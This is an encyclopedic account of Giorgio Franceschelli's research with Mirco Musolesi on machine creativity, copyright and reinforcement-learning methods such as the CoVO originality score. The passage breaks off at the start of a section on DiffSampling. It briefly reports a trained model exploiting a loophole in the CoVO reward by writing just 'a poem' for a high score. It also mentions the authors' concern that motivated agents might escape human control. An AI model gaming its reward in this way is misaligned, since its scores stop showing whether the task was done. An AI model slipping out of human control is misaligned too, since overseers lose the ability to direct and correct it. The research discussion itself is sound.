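# Giorgio Franceschelli: career and research on machine creativity and copyright

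## Education, collaboration with Mirco Musolesi, and present role

Giorgio Franceschelli is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Bologna. He works in computational creativity, the study and building of systems whose behaviour would count as creative in a person. He has written on whether such systems really are creative, how to make their output more original, and how copyright law applies to the works used to train them and the works they produce. He came to the subject through law, with a first thesis in 2018 on copyright in AI-generated art. He began technical research later and has done almost all of it with Mirco Musolesi, a computer scientist who holds professorships at both University College London (UCL) and Bologna.

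The machines in question are mostly generative models. A generative model learns the patterns of a set of examples, such as poems or photographs of faces, and produces new items like them. Franceschelli (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity*, his doctoral thesis, gives the definition in terms of probability. The examples come from some unknown distribution, the model approximates that distribution, and a sample from the model then looks as if it had the same origin as the examples. A language model is a generative model of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the tokens before it, so that the probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is a product:

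$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) point out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that recent systems that use tools and plan over many steps still run this same prediction in a loop.

### Degrees at Bologna

Giorgio Franceschelli earned all three of his degrees at the University of Bologna. According to his curriculum vitae, he completed the first, a bachelor's in computer engineering, in October 2018, graduating cum laude. He wrote his thesis under Claudia Cevenini, who teaches computer law to the university's engineering students, and in 2019 he published a book in Italian, *I, Artist*, on the same question. He had already written on a subject outside engineering in 2016, when he contributed an essay on sound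 and cultural progress to an Italian collection.

For his master's degree, also in computer engineering, he turned from the law of machine-made art to the technology that produces it. He joined Musolesi's research group in September 2020, when he began a thesis on creativity and generative deep learning (generative models built from many-layered neural networks), and graduated cum laude in February 2021. That November the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA) gave the thesis its Leonardo Lesmo award for the best master's thesis on AI in Italy. The prize is worth 500 euros and, according to AIxIA's *“Leonardo Lesmo” M.Sc. Thesis Award (annual)*, is open to recent graduates of any Italian university.

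According to the timeline in Franceschelli's *About Me*, he and Musolesi posted a survey of creativity and machine learning in April 2021 and an analysis of copyright in generative deep learning in May. They had therefore posted papers on the subjects of both of Franceschelli's theses before he started the doctorate in November. The survey was published in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* three years after it was posted.

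### Musolesi and the Machine Intelligence Lab

Musolesi has studied and worked at the same two universities. According to the University of Bologna's *Mirco Musolesi*, he earned a degree in electronic engineering at Bologna in 2002 and a doctorate at UCL in 2007, then worked at Dartmouth College, Cambridge, St Andrews and Birmingham, where he became Reader in Networked Systems and Data Science. He returned to UCL in 2015. In October 2019 UCL promoted him to full professor, and he took up a second full professorship at Bologna the same month. He had held the Bologna chair for eleven months when Franceschelli began his master's thesis under his supervision.

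Musolesi leads the Machine Intelligence Lab, which operates at both universities. Franceschelli's one listed stay abroad was at UCL, where he was a visiting doctoral student from September to December 2023. Musolesi was again his supervisor, so he remained in the same group. During the visit, he worked on two ingredients of human creativity that he wanted to study in generative models: the ability to evaluate one's own work and agency (the capacity for intentional action).

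As of December 2025 Franceschelli listed twelve research papers on his CV. Musolesi is a co-author of all twelve, and on nine of them there is nobody else. The other three have wider teams:

- Cevenini, his first supervisor, joined the pair for a 2024 paper on copyright and model weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what a model does.
- A 2025 paper on designing molecules has four further authors: Calcagno, Serfilippi, Garavelli and Rivalta. It uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, in which a system learns to act so as to earn more of a numerical reward.
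- Serfilippi is also the first author of a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning itself, with Corradi as the fourth member of the team.

Franceschelli co-supervised Luca Serfilippi's 2023 master's thesis on molecular design, and the molecule paper probably grew out of it.

The 2019 book and the 2016 essay are the only solo works on the list, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which ideas are Franceschelli's and which are Musolesi's. But Franceschelli is the first author on ten of the twelve papers, and in computer science the first author has usually done most of the work.

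### The doctoral thesis

Musolesi supervised Franceschelli's doctorate, and Paolo Torroni co-supervised it. Alessandro Bogliolo and Delmiro Fernandez-Reyes served as external reviewers. Franceschelli defended the thesis on 9 April 2025.

It starts from the complaint that ordinary training pushes a generative model to imitate its examples as closely as it can. Franceschelli uses the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of creativity, which instead requires an idea or product to have value, novelty and surprise. Value means that it makes a good contribution to its field. Novelty means that it differs from what came before, either in its maker's experience or in anyone's. Surprise is the degree to which it goes against expectation.

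Franceschelli concedes that imitation looks like the opposite of novelty, but proposes that a model should imitate the distribution behind its examples, meaning the whole range of things that could belong to the genre, rather than the individual works. This resolves perhaps half of the problem. A model that has learned the range of the sonnet can produce an unfamiliar sonnet, but nothing in its training favors unfamiliar sonnets over familiar ones.

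Adding novelty and surprise to a neural network's training target is difficult, partly for mathematical reasons. The network learns through small adjustments to its weights, and the usual way of computing them requires a differentiable target, one that changes smoothly and calculably as the weights change. Value, novelty and surprise are hard to quantify, and even harder to express in differentiable form. Franceschelli considers the existing attempts unsatisfactory.

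Reinforcement learning does not require the rule that produces the reward to be differentiable, so the reward can come from a person's judgement or a program's score. The learner observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a number as its reward and enters a new state. Over many rounds, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Franceschelli's second reason for using reinforcement learning is more of an analogy, that people also learn to do creative work by doing it.

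From this he draws two research questions. Can creativity improve reinforcement learning? And can reinforcement learning make generative models more creative?

For the first, he drew on the Overfitted Brain hypothesis, which holds that dreams stop the brain from fitting itself too tightly to the day's events by supplying experiences unlike them. Some reinforcement-learning systems already practise on imagined episodes generated from an internal model of their world, but their designers try to keep those episodes realistic. Franceschelli deliberately distorted such episodes and trained a system on them, giving it only limited experience of the real environment. He tested the system in four environments from ProcGen, a collection of simple video games whose levels vary from one play to the next.

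In *Research Work*, the list of papers on his website, Franceschelli reports that in games with sparse rewards, the dream-trained system coped better with unfamiliar situations than systems trained on realistic imagined episodes or on the collected experience alone. So the answer to the first question is yes when rewards are sparse, though the evidence comes from a small set of games.

A separate chapter addresses the second question. In it, he builds a score for value and originality and uses it as the reward, once for poems and once for mathematics problems. Later chapters go beyond the thesis's two questions. One proposes two ways of selecting a model's output without reinforcement learning. Another discusses social and legal issues: whether today's models are creative, whether they have agency, how working with them affects people's agency, and how copyright law can handle both the training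 and the results. The thesis therefore brings together most of what he and Musolesi had written together by then.

### Posts, prizes and teaching

Franceschelli held a research post before he finished his doctorate. His CV lists an *assegno di ricerca*, a fixed-term Italian research contract, at Bologna from 8 January 2024, and a renewal that ran to 7 January 2026. The topic of the first contract was AI for monitoring and automated testing of new-generation networks, which has no obvious connection with creativity. None of the papers on his CV is about communication networks, so they don't show what he did on that topic.

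In November 2023 he won a doctoral prize for interdisciplinary research from Bologna's Institute of Advanced Studies (ISA). The University of Bologna's *Financial contribution aimed at the research activities of PhD students* (2023) offered second-year doctoral students nine prizes of 2,000 euros each to spend on research. The winners then presented their projects to the institute's scientific council and visiting fellows. The competition was internal, unlike the Lesmo award, which was national but worth less money.

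Franceschelli's teaching, like his research, combines law and computing. He began in 2019, while still a master's student, as tutor for a course on information technology and law. In April 2026 the University of Bologna's *Giorgio Franceschelli* page listed him as tutor for two courses, Musolesi's Autonomous and Adaptive Systems and Cevenini's Computer Law. Musolesi and Cevenini had supervised his earlier theses. He gave a seminar on machine creativity to Musolesi's students every year from 2023 to 2025, and in 2025 he taught the unit on generative AI and creativity in an open online course from the University of Urbino. By the end of that year he had co-supervised seven master's theses, on subjects ranging from poetry generation to memorisation in language models, and two bachelor's theses, both on AI and intellectual property.

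Outside the university, he lectured at Adobe and the MIT Media Lab in 2022 and at Bocconi University in 2023. Reporters have interviewed him, mostly about copyright. He has reviewed papers for nine journals, including *Nature Communications*, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Philosophy & Technology*. He also sat on the programme committee of the 2026 AAAI conference, a large general AI conference, and served as an expert on creativity for the OECD's indicators of AI capability.

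Franceschelli's work had 507 citations on Google Scholar on 1 December 2025. By 29 December it had 528, according to *Curriculum Vitae italiano*, the Italian version of his CV. His h-index was then 7, meaning that seven of his publications had at least seven citations each. Only six had ten or more, so those six must account for most of the total.

### Present role

The last contract on either version of his CV ended on 7 January 2026, but both versions date from December 2025 and could easily omit a renewal or a new post. He seems to have stayed at the University of Bologna. The April 2026 paper on AI agents gives Bologna as his affiliation, and in late May 2026 the university still listed him as a research fellow and teaching tutor in its Department of Computer Science and Engineering, with agentic AI among his research keywords. Staff pages can lag behind contracts, so this is fair evidence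 for spring 2026 and weaker evidence for the months since.

His own website leaves his present role unclear. He introduces himself as a researcher at Bologna in *About Me*, but the newest item there is from April 2025. On two other pages, *Research Work* and *Teaching and Talks*, he is still listed as a "PhD student", though he has not been one since he defended his thesis that same month.

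## Whether language models and agents can be creative

In *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023, published in *AI & Society* in 2025), Franceschelli and Musolesi argued that a language model can produce things that look creative without being creative itself. They conceded more in their April 2026 paper on agents, which are tool-using systems that run a language model in a loop, accepting that these systems already produce creative work, though not of the most radical kind. They maintained that the systems still lack much of what makes a person creative.

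### Three forms of creativity

Both papers start from Boden's work. Franceschelli also used her criteria of value, novelty and surprise in his thesis. Boden distinguishes three forms of creativity by how surprising the result is. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in an analogy or a collage. Exploratory creativity finds something new within a conceptual space, the rules and habits that determine what is possible in a domain. Franceschelli's example in the thesis is a new way of cutting fries. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, making previously inconceivable ideas possible, as free verse did in poetry and abstract painting did in art.

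In 2023 Franceschelli and his co-author accepted that language models produce valuable text but found novelty harder to establish. A text that is absent from the training data is new to the model, and it may also be new to history, since developers train these models on nearly everything available. But a model that learns by imitation stays close to what people have already written unless an unusual prompt leads it elsewhere. The case for surprise was the weakest. A model can write a poem about a mathematical theory, but the surprising part is the idea of putting the theory into verse, which came from the user. They concluded that models might manage combinational or exploratory creativity, but that the training methods of the time ruled out transformational creativity.

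Many readers still find the output creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute this to what they call B-novelty, or novelty in the eye of the beholder. People compare a text with what they themselves have read, not with everything its producer or humanity has already seen. This is true, but people judge human poems the same way, so if B-novelty is a reason to discount praise for a machine's poem, it is also a reason to discount much of the praise for human poems.

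### Product, process, press and person

In 1961 the education scholar Mel Rhodes sorted definitions of creativity into four perspectives. Product is the finished work, and process covers the motivation, learning and thinking behind it. Press is Rhodes's word for the influence of the surroundings on the work, and person covers the maker's personality, intellect and values.

Language models did badly on everything except the product. A person typically begins a creative process with some interest in the task, recalls what is relevant, produces several responses and tests them before choosing. A language model in 2023 had no interest in the task and didn't test its responses unless someone asked it to. Press was a problem because the model stopped learning once its training ended. Artists respond to a domain that changes as critics and the public accept new works, but the model kept working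 from one fixed version of that domain. Franceschelli and Musolesi compare the model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. It keeps all its abilities but has to collect the facts of its situation again each time it "wakes up". They think the model also falls short on the person because it has no self to express.

They sort these failings into "easy" and "hard" problems, a distinction borrowed from the philosopher David Chalmers's work on consciousness. The easy problems have an identifiable technical fix, even if nobody has built it yet. For example, a model could learn to aim at novelty, explore alternatives or assess its own drafts. The hard problem is to make a system that intends to create and is aware of itself doing so.

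Engineers made quick progress on the easy problems. An agent can check a draft and try again if it isn't good enough, and it can react to other agents and to a changing environment. In 2026 Franceschelli and Musolesi agreed that agents address most of these problems, at least in part.

### The argument that agents cannot transform a domain

The 2026 paper separates the product from the other three perspectives. Functionalist creativity depends on the observable qualities of what a system produces, while ontological creativity depends on the process, the social setting and the maker behind the product.

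Agents can show functionalist creativity in a finished product or in a single action, and one doesn't guarantee the other. A chef may invent a new way to cut carrots that makes no difference to the stew, and a series of ordinary steps may end in an extraordinary combination.

Agents cannot transform a domain, in Franceschelli and Musolesi's view, because an agent chooses an action by predicting a likely continuation of its prompt and so follows the rules it learned from human writing. Some agents can now write new tools for themselves, but these tools have the same limits because the same language model writes them. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that the new tools fill gaps in an existing space without changing it.

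They take their name for the missing ability from the philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. Ord considers a learner that knows the value of some function at the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and has to guess its value at a new point $x$. The kind of guess depends on whether the new point is a weighted sum of the old ones:

$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

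If the new point can be written as a weighted sum of the examples with every weight between 0 and 1, it lies among them and the guess is interpolation. If some weights must fall outside that range, the point lies beyond the examples but in a direction they already cover, and the guess is extrapolation. If no weights work, the point lies in a new direction and the guess is hyperpolation.

Ord's example is a lamp that casts a patch of light on a wall, where the edge of the patch is a hyperbola. If someone measures the height of the edge at several places along the wall, estimating the height between two of them is interpolation, and estimating it further along the wall is extrapolation. Estimating where the light would fall on a sheet of card out in the room is hyperpolation. This is possible because the curve on the wall, $\sqrt{x^2 + 1}$, is a slice at $y = 1$ through a simpler shape, the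 cone $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. Someone who recognises the cone can use it to predict the light throughout the room.

Boden describes transformational creativity as altering, adding or deleting dimensions of a conceptual space, and Ord notes that this is close to hyperpolation. Franceschelli and Musolesi also connect it with abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. They acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics, but they class this as closer to induction and extrapolation because the model found the formula by spotting a pattern in simplified expressions.

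### Weak points in the argument

The weakest step is inferring "subject to human limits" from "a probability model of human language". In principle, a language model gives every token some probability, so it could produce any text. Training only makes some texts far less likely than others. A search that draws many samples and reliably recognises good ones can therefore find texts that a single draw would almost never produce.

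Ord discusses evolution, the extreme case, at length. Mutations are blind changes to DNA, but the environment tests each result, and a long run of small tested changes produced eyes and wings, which were far outside the range of life three billion years ago. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can test results in a similar way. Poetry has no comparable test, so the argument is stronger for poetry.

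Franceschelli and Musolesi also write that an agent can't break with its learned understanding of a subject unless fine-tuning (a shorter round of training after the main one) has pushed it away from the human model. This exception is large because, as they note, developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, for human approval or for qualities such as correctness. A model rewarded for correct proofs, for example, is no longer simply a model of what people would write.

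The 2023 paper also conceded that other training might let a model forget the rules it had learned and forge new ones. It set this possibility aside because fine-tuning at the time aimed to match human preferences and made text less varied. That was a fair answer for chatbots but is a poor one for models trained on problems with checkable answers. Franceschelli's own experiments, which use fine-tuning to make text more original, would make little sense if training could not move a model beyond its learned rules.

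The geometrical terms also raise problems. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that the chance of a new point falling among the examples shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions rises, unless the number of examples grows exponentially. Images and texts have many dimensions, so almost any new one counts as extrapolation, even if it is dull. Under Ord's formal definition, hyperpolation is usually impossible once the examples outnumber the dimensions, because they then span the whole space and leave no new direction. Ord suggests a version in which the examples lie on a curved surface inside the space, but Franceschelli and Musolesi offer no way of finding that surface for proofs or poems, so their claim that agents cannot hyperpolate is an analogy.

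Franceschelli and Musolesi also have no test for transformational creativity. Psychologists have shown people examples from a space of $n$ dimensions and asked them to extend the pattern to $n + 1$, but designing such tasks for every use of AI would itself take transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing "an open, and potentially unsolvable, problem". They expect that if agents ever show this ability, they will do so by inventing a new programming paradigm or deriving a new non-Euclidean geometry. If no test is possible, the claim that agents lack the ability has to rest on the premise about probability models.

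### The OECD scale

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) rest on the same premise. They rate AI on nine abilities, including creativity, with five levels for each. Level 1 covers what AI mastered long ago. Levels 4 and 5 generally cover what AI cannot yet do reliably, and a level 5 system would match every aspect of the human ability. On the creativity scale, the experts describe level 2 systems as producing useful and occasionally novel work. Level 3 systems produce outputs that depart significantly from their training data and challenge traditional boundaries. They also apply their skills to new tasks and integrate ideas across domains.

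As of November 2024, the experts rated AI as a whole at level 3, citing AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games. They rated language models at level 2, arguing that a probabilistic architecture and human training data prevent them from producing anything "substantially distinct from existing human knowledge". AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, not from human games, so the difference in ratings may have more to do with what each system learned from than with probabilistic architecture.

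The OECD names both Franceschelli and Musolesi among the experts who developed the indicators, so the rating is not independent support for their view.

### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as a statement about satisfying many constraints at once, where even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value the other must take. The conjecture holds that no efficient method can reliably distinguish games where nearly all the constraints can be satisfied together from games where hardly any can, unless a whole class of famously hard problems is actually easy.

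The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quoted the messages she sent on the evening of the release. Proofs in this area typically encode a candidate solution redundantly, so that a test can expose a bad one by reading a few positions. Moshkovitz wrote that this proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that the code was neither the long code nor the short code, both already known to specialists.

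This seems to contradict the view that a language model cannot depart from what already exists. It also looks different from OpenAI's success in May 2026, when a model found a counterexample to a conjecture about unit distances that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called that result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which is close to a textbook case of combinational creativity. The October results also don't seem to come from a broad search for counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the 372, and most of the others are general proofs.

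Franceschelli and Musolesi wrote before any of this, but they could reply that it would be exploratory creativity, however brilliant. A new code is a new object of a familiar kind, and the model used it to prove a statement that the computer scientist Subhash Khot had formulated, under unchanged rules of proof. Their paper quotes Einstein and Infeld's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, and here people supplied the roughly 4,000 problems. The paper also says that the most creative outputs so far have depended on careful prompting. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't judge how much the prompts contributed to the rest.

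They could also say it is too early to tell. Moshkovitz reacted on the first evening to a paper she found impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

Who set the problems matters for motivation, but it shouldn't count for much here, because functionalist creativity is defined by the output alone. People also become famous for new answers to old questions. In mathematics, a new object is hard to distinguish from a new space. Complex numbers were introduced to solve cubic equations and ended up changing what counts as a number.

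The October proof seems to refute the strong version of the claim, that a language model cannot produce anything substantially unlike what people have already made. If so, it also refutes the OECD experts' reason for keeping language models at level 2. The weaker version, that no agent has yet transformed a domain, could still be true. That depends largely on whether mathematicians use the construction for things they could not previously conceive. In an update two days after the original post, Aaronson wrote that he had no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in these papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

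### Motivation, memory and intention

The proof has much less bearing on ontological creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi find that agents lack intrinsic motivation, continual learning and intentionality. OpenAI's model illustrates the lack of intrinsic motivation, since it worked on the conjecture because people told it to. Agents lack continual learning because the underlying language model stays the same, even when they save notes or new tools for later. Many researchers are working on this technical problem. Agents lack intentionality because they have no purposes of their own and cannot decline to produce an output.

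They link all three gaps to a lack of consciousness. For intentionality, they rely on the philosopher John Searle, who held that a state is intentional only if its owner could, at least in principle, think or experience it consciously. This view is contested, and someone who rejects it could accept every technical fact in the paper and still say that agents have intentions.

In the thesis, Franceschelli lists six dimensions of agency and finds that systems built around a generative model meet some version of four: autonomy, goal orientation, perception and social ability. Even their autonomy is narrow, because they choose what to write but not whether or when to act. They do not meet the other two, intentionality and responsibility. Responsibility requires an agent to know what it is doing and to decide freely to do it. Franceschelli argues that even a model that refuses a request is not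 deciding freely, because training made it refuse and it could not have done otherwise.

That answer may also imply that people never refuse freely, since their refusals have causes too, in upbringing and temperament. Yet many philosophers think an action can be free even if it has causes. Consciousness might distinguish people from machines, but Franceschelli cites work that finds no barrier to consciousness in future machines.

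The practical part of the discussion is more persuasive. A shopper who buys a keyboard because it is "Amazon's choice" still makes the decision. An editor who asks ChatGPT for an article and publishes it immediately has handed over the decision, but chose to do so and therefore remains responsible. A musician who reworks a song and a model's arrangements in response to each other loses no agency. Franceschelli concludes that people who rely too heavily on AI can lose control but are still responsible.

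### Which kinds of creativity to build

Franceschelli and Musolesi want agents to have more functionalist creativity, including the transformational kind. They point out that new styles seldom abolish old ones, as figurative painting survived abstraction and Euclidean geometry survived its rivals. They also expect less derivative systems to carry less legal risk and to work beside human creators instead of replacing them. That last expectation is doubtful, because a machine that produces original work of high quality could compete for all creative work, not just the routine work that an imitative machine threatens. In the same paper, they warn that agents may displace jobs in art and research and weaken people's sense of control over the ability to create.

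They are far more cautious about intrinsic motivation. They think a synthetic version, which reinforcement learning researchers already use to reward a system for exploring unfamiliar territory, could help agents find several ways of solving a problem. But they worry about agents having a genuine interest in a task, because an agent might enjoy something useless or stray too far from the request, "potentially allowing agents to escape human control". Continual learning raises a similar concern, because an agent that set its own goals and developed its own reward functions might stop being a useful tool.

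This is probably as close as Franceschelli's work comes to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The warning is brief, and it ties the danger too closely to authentic motivation. A synthetic drive to explore could also be dangerous if it outweighed the user's instructions, because loss of control depends on what a system does, whether or not it enjoys doing it. Franceschelli and Musolesi come close to this point when they write that systems able to choose their own learning strategies and pursue complex objectives may show a "functional autonomy" that reduces direct human control. An agent could have such autonomy without ontological creativity.

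## Methods for making generated text more original

A model trained to imitate its examples drifts towards typical output. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *DiffSampling*, list the symptoms in language models, which reproduce training data, repeat themselves and favour the most common words and grammatical patterns. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that spreads the choice of the next token more evenly. At temperature $\tau$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

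$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% for two tokens become 75% and 25%. The less likely token may be a fresh image or a grammatical mistake, and a higher temperature raises its probability by the same amount in either case. In an early version of *DiffSampling*, a model solved 20.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems at a temperature of 1, 18.4% at 1.5 and only 2.5% at 2. Its wording was by far the most varied at 2, but most of the text was probably nonsense.

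A better method has to distinguish fresh text from bad text without a person reading every line. The 2021 survey of creativity and machine learning reviewed the automatic methods then available for evaluating creative output. In 2024 Franceschelli and his co-author published a second survey, on reinforcement learning for generative AI, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Franceschelli distinguishes three uses for reinforcement learning: generating output without a specified objective, maximising an objective that can be written as a function, and instilling qualities that no function easily captures. He has mostly tried to write a function for originality, although it seems to belong in the third group.

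His first attempt was DeepCreativity (2022), which scores value, novelty and surprise with generative models instead of human judges. He and Musolesi tested it on nineteenth-century American poetry and reported that it worked, but that is a narrow test for a measure they meant to be generally applicable.

### The CoVO score

His second attempt, the score that Franceschelli used as a reward in his thesis, is called CoVO, short for Context-based Value and Originality. It needs only a language model, a request and a text written in response:

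$$s = \lambda_v \log p(\text{request} \mid \text{text}) - \lambda_o \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{request})$$

The first term measures value, in the narrow sense of how well the text fits the request. To compute it, the program gives the model the text with a prompt to infer the instruction behind it, then takes the probability of the real instruction. If a poem is recognisably a dark limerick, the model will assign a high probability to "dark limerick". The second term measures originality, meaning how improbable the text is for the model given the request. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_o$ set the balance between the terms. Both log-probabilities are averaged per token, so a text doesn't gain originality just by being long.

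To see how the terms combine, suppose someone asks for a poem about the sea and both weights are 1. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values closer to zero indicate more probable results.

| Invented response | Request given text | Text given request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional poem about the sea | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unusual poem about the sea | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated nonsense | −7.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 |
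| Nonsense that repeats the request | −2.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |

The score ranks the unusual poem above the conventional one because the unusual poem is much less predictable and almost as easy to match to the request. It ranks unrelated nonsense last. But nonsense that repeats the request scores far higher than everything else, because the repeated words make the request easy to guess and the rest of the text is very improbable.

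The weakness goes deeper than one trick. By Bayes' rule, for a model whose probabilities are consistent with each other,

$$\log p(\text{request} \mid \text{text}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{request}) = \log p(\text{request}) - \log p(\text{text})$$

With equal weights and total log-probabilities instead of averages, the fit between text and request would cancel out, and the score for any given request would favour text that is improbable in general. Averaging per token gives the value term more weight when the request is much shorter than the text, as it is for most poems, because each token of the request then counts for more. When the text is shorter than the request, averaging gives originality more weight. Real language models don't obey Bayes' rule exactly when they answer differently worded prompts, but the balance between value and originality still depends heavily on details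 like length.

Franceschelli and Musolesi made one more adjustment by comparing each token's probability with that of the most probable token in the same position, so a surprising word adds less to the originality term where every word was unlikely. When they removed this adjustment, the originality term could double and outweigh value, and the poems became less grammatical.

### From score to reward

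Franceschelli and his co-author trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each request, the model writes four responses, and an unchanged copy of the original model scores them with CoVO. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. They trained only a small set of added weights, which takes far fewer computing resources than training the whole model.

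In some runs they also applied a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. This should discourage the kind of nonsense in the last row of the table, since the original model would almost never write it. But the penalty also reduces originality somewhat, because it counteracts the originality term, which rewards the model for writing what the original would not.

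They revised the work in the summer of 2026 and left out details that would identify them, as anonymous peer review requires, so it had probably not been published by then. They have yet to check whether people agree with the CoVO score, and they call this a key direction for future work. The evidence for the score therefore comes from automatic measurements on three tasks.

### Poems

For poetry, Franceschelli and Musolesi trained Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B on requests that combined five tones with five forms, such as a happy sonnet or a mysterious haiku. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt began with three sample poems, by Robert Frost, Emily Dickinson and William Carlos Williams. To detect copying, they collected about 84,000 public-domain poems from Project Gutenberg and looked for the longest run of tokens that each generated poem shared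 with any of them.

The clearest success was with Llama, whose longest copied run fell from 149 tokens to 8 after training with CoVO alone, and to 16 when the KL penalty was added. Before training, when asked for a happy sonnet, it had produced Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow" almost in full. CoVO correctly identified this as the worst case, giving it an originality score of 0.017, the lowest of all the untrained model's poems.

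Llama's poems also met the line requirements of the requested form less often. The share that did fell from 36% to 8% with CoVO alone, and to 30% with the penalty. Only one of 25 limericks from the version without the penalty had anything like a traditional opening, "There was an old dog". The model also exploited the loophole, once receiving one of the highest scores for writing just "a poem".

A high score does not reliably show that a poem has the requested form, even when the model is untrained. Asked for a poignant tanka, the untrained Llama produced its highest-scoring text: "if your dreams / cannot comfort you, / why not try reality?" The reply is witty, but it has three lines, and a tanka has five.

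Qwen gained little because it copied hardly anything to begin with, and its longest copied run went from 8 tokens to 7. A separate classifier judged how well the poems matched the requested tone. Qwen's average score fell from 0.82 to 0.74 with CoVO alone and to 0.78 with the penalty, while Llama's rose from 0.63 to 0.66, which is well within the margin of error. Training did not significantly raise value or originality, as CoVO measures them, for either model. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that the two terms may have worked against each other. The poetry experiment is therefore good evidence that CoVO training can stop a model from reciting, but weak evidence that it makes the poems better.

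### Mathematics problems

Mathematics is easier to assess than poetry because a program can check the answer. Franceschelli and Musolesi took MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a model that other researchers had already trained on mathematics problems, and trained it further on 14,876 questions, rewarding it for its CoVO score, for correct answers, or for both. CoVO applied only to the working, so the model could score well on originality by reaching the same answer in a different way.

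They tested CoVO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Accuracy changed very little. On GSM8K, the original model solved 77.96% of the problems, the version trained only for correctness 78.18%, and the version trained for both correctness and CoVO 78.33%. On MATH, the figures were 33.55%, 33.19% and 33.76%. The combined reward's gain over the original model is about five problems out of 1,319 on GSM8K and ten out of 4,546 on MATH. CoVO with the KL penalty but no reward for correctness did worst on MATH, at 32.79%.

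The variety of wording on MATH rose by about 2% with CoVO alone, while a measure of variety in meaning stayed flat. Franceschelli and Musolesi also read the solutions and found them very similar across all versions. CoVO mainly shifted the model to close alternatives, which were occasionally better. In one problem, a boy with $50 buys a shirt and a pair of shorts in a 30% sale. The original model discounted only the shirt and concluded that he had nothing left, while the CoVO version discounted both and correctly found that he had $8 left. Adding CoVO to the correctness reward made training take 50% longer, a large increase for such a small change.

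### Ten answers to one prompt

CoVO did best on NoveltyBench, a test in which a model gives ten responses to the same prompt. A classifier sorts the ten into groups of equivalent answers, and the number of groups is the novelty score. A second model rates each response for quality, but a response that repeats an earlier answer scores zero. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained two instruction-following models on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then tested them on 100 prompts that the benchmark's creators had chosen by hand.

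| Model | Training | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 3.90 | 4.31 |
| | CoVO | 3.89 | 8.71 |
| | CoVO and KL penalty | 4.88 | 7.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| | CoVO | 3.91 | 4.52 |
| | CoVO and KL penalty | 3.85 | 4.31 |

With CoVO alone, Llama's novelty doubled and its total quality stayed the same. Repeated answers add nothing to total quality, so twice as many distinct answers should have raised it if they were as good as the old ones. The average distinct answer was therefore probably much worse. With the KL penalty, Llama improved substantially on both measures.

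The novelty scores also overstate the method's benefit, because the classifier seems to count a new sentence pattern as a new answer. Asked to name a Spanish-speaking country, the original Llama named three countries in ten attempts and scored 3 for novelty. The CoVO version named four and scored 7. The version with the KL penalty named only two, Mexico and Colombia, but scored 5. The classifier also misses new answers when the wording barely changes. When the original model picked random US zip codes, it gave nine different codes in almost identical sentences and scored 0.

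Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that the effect is strongest in the form of the answers, though they also found more varied content in some cases. For example, when asked for a title for the memoir of an early machine translation researcher, the trained models relied less on obvious words like "translation" and "bits".

The size of the gain also depends on how the program words its request for the model to guess the original request. One rewording raised Qwen's novelty after CoVO training from 4.52 to 6.03 and its quality from 3.91 to 4.50. The models in all three experiments had between three and eight billion weights, so it is unclear how much the method would change the far larger models that most people use.

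### DiffSampling

Unlike CoVO, which changes the model, DiffSampling changes only how the program picks each token. Franceschelli and Musolesi published DiffSampling in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025.

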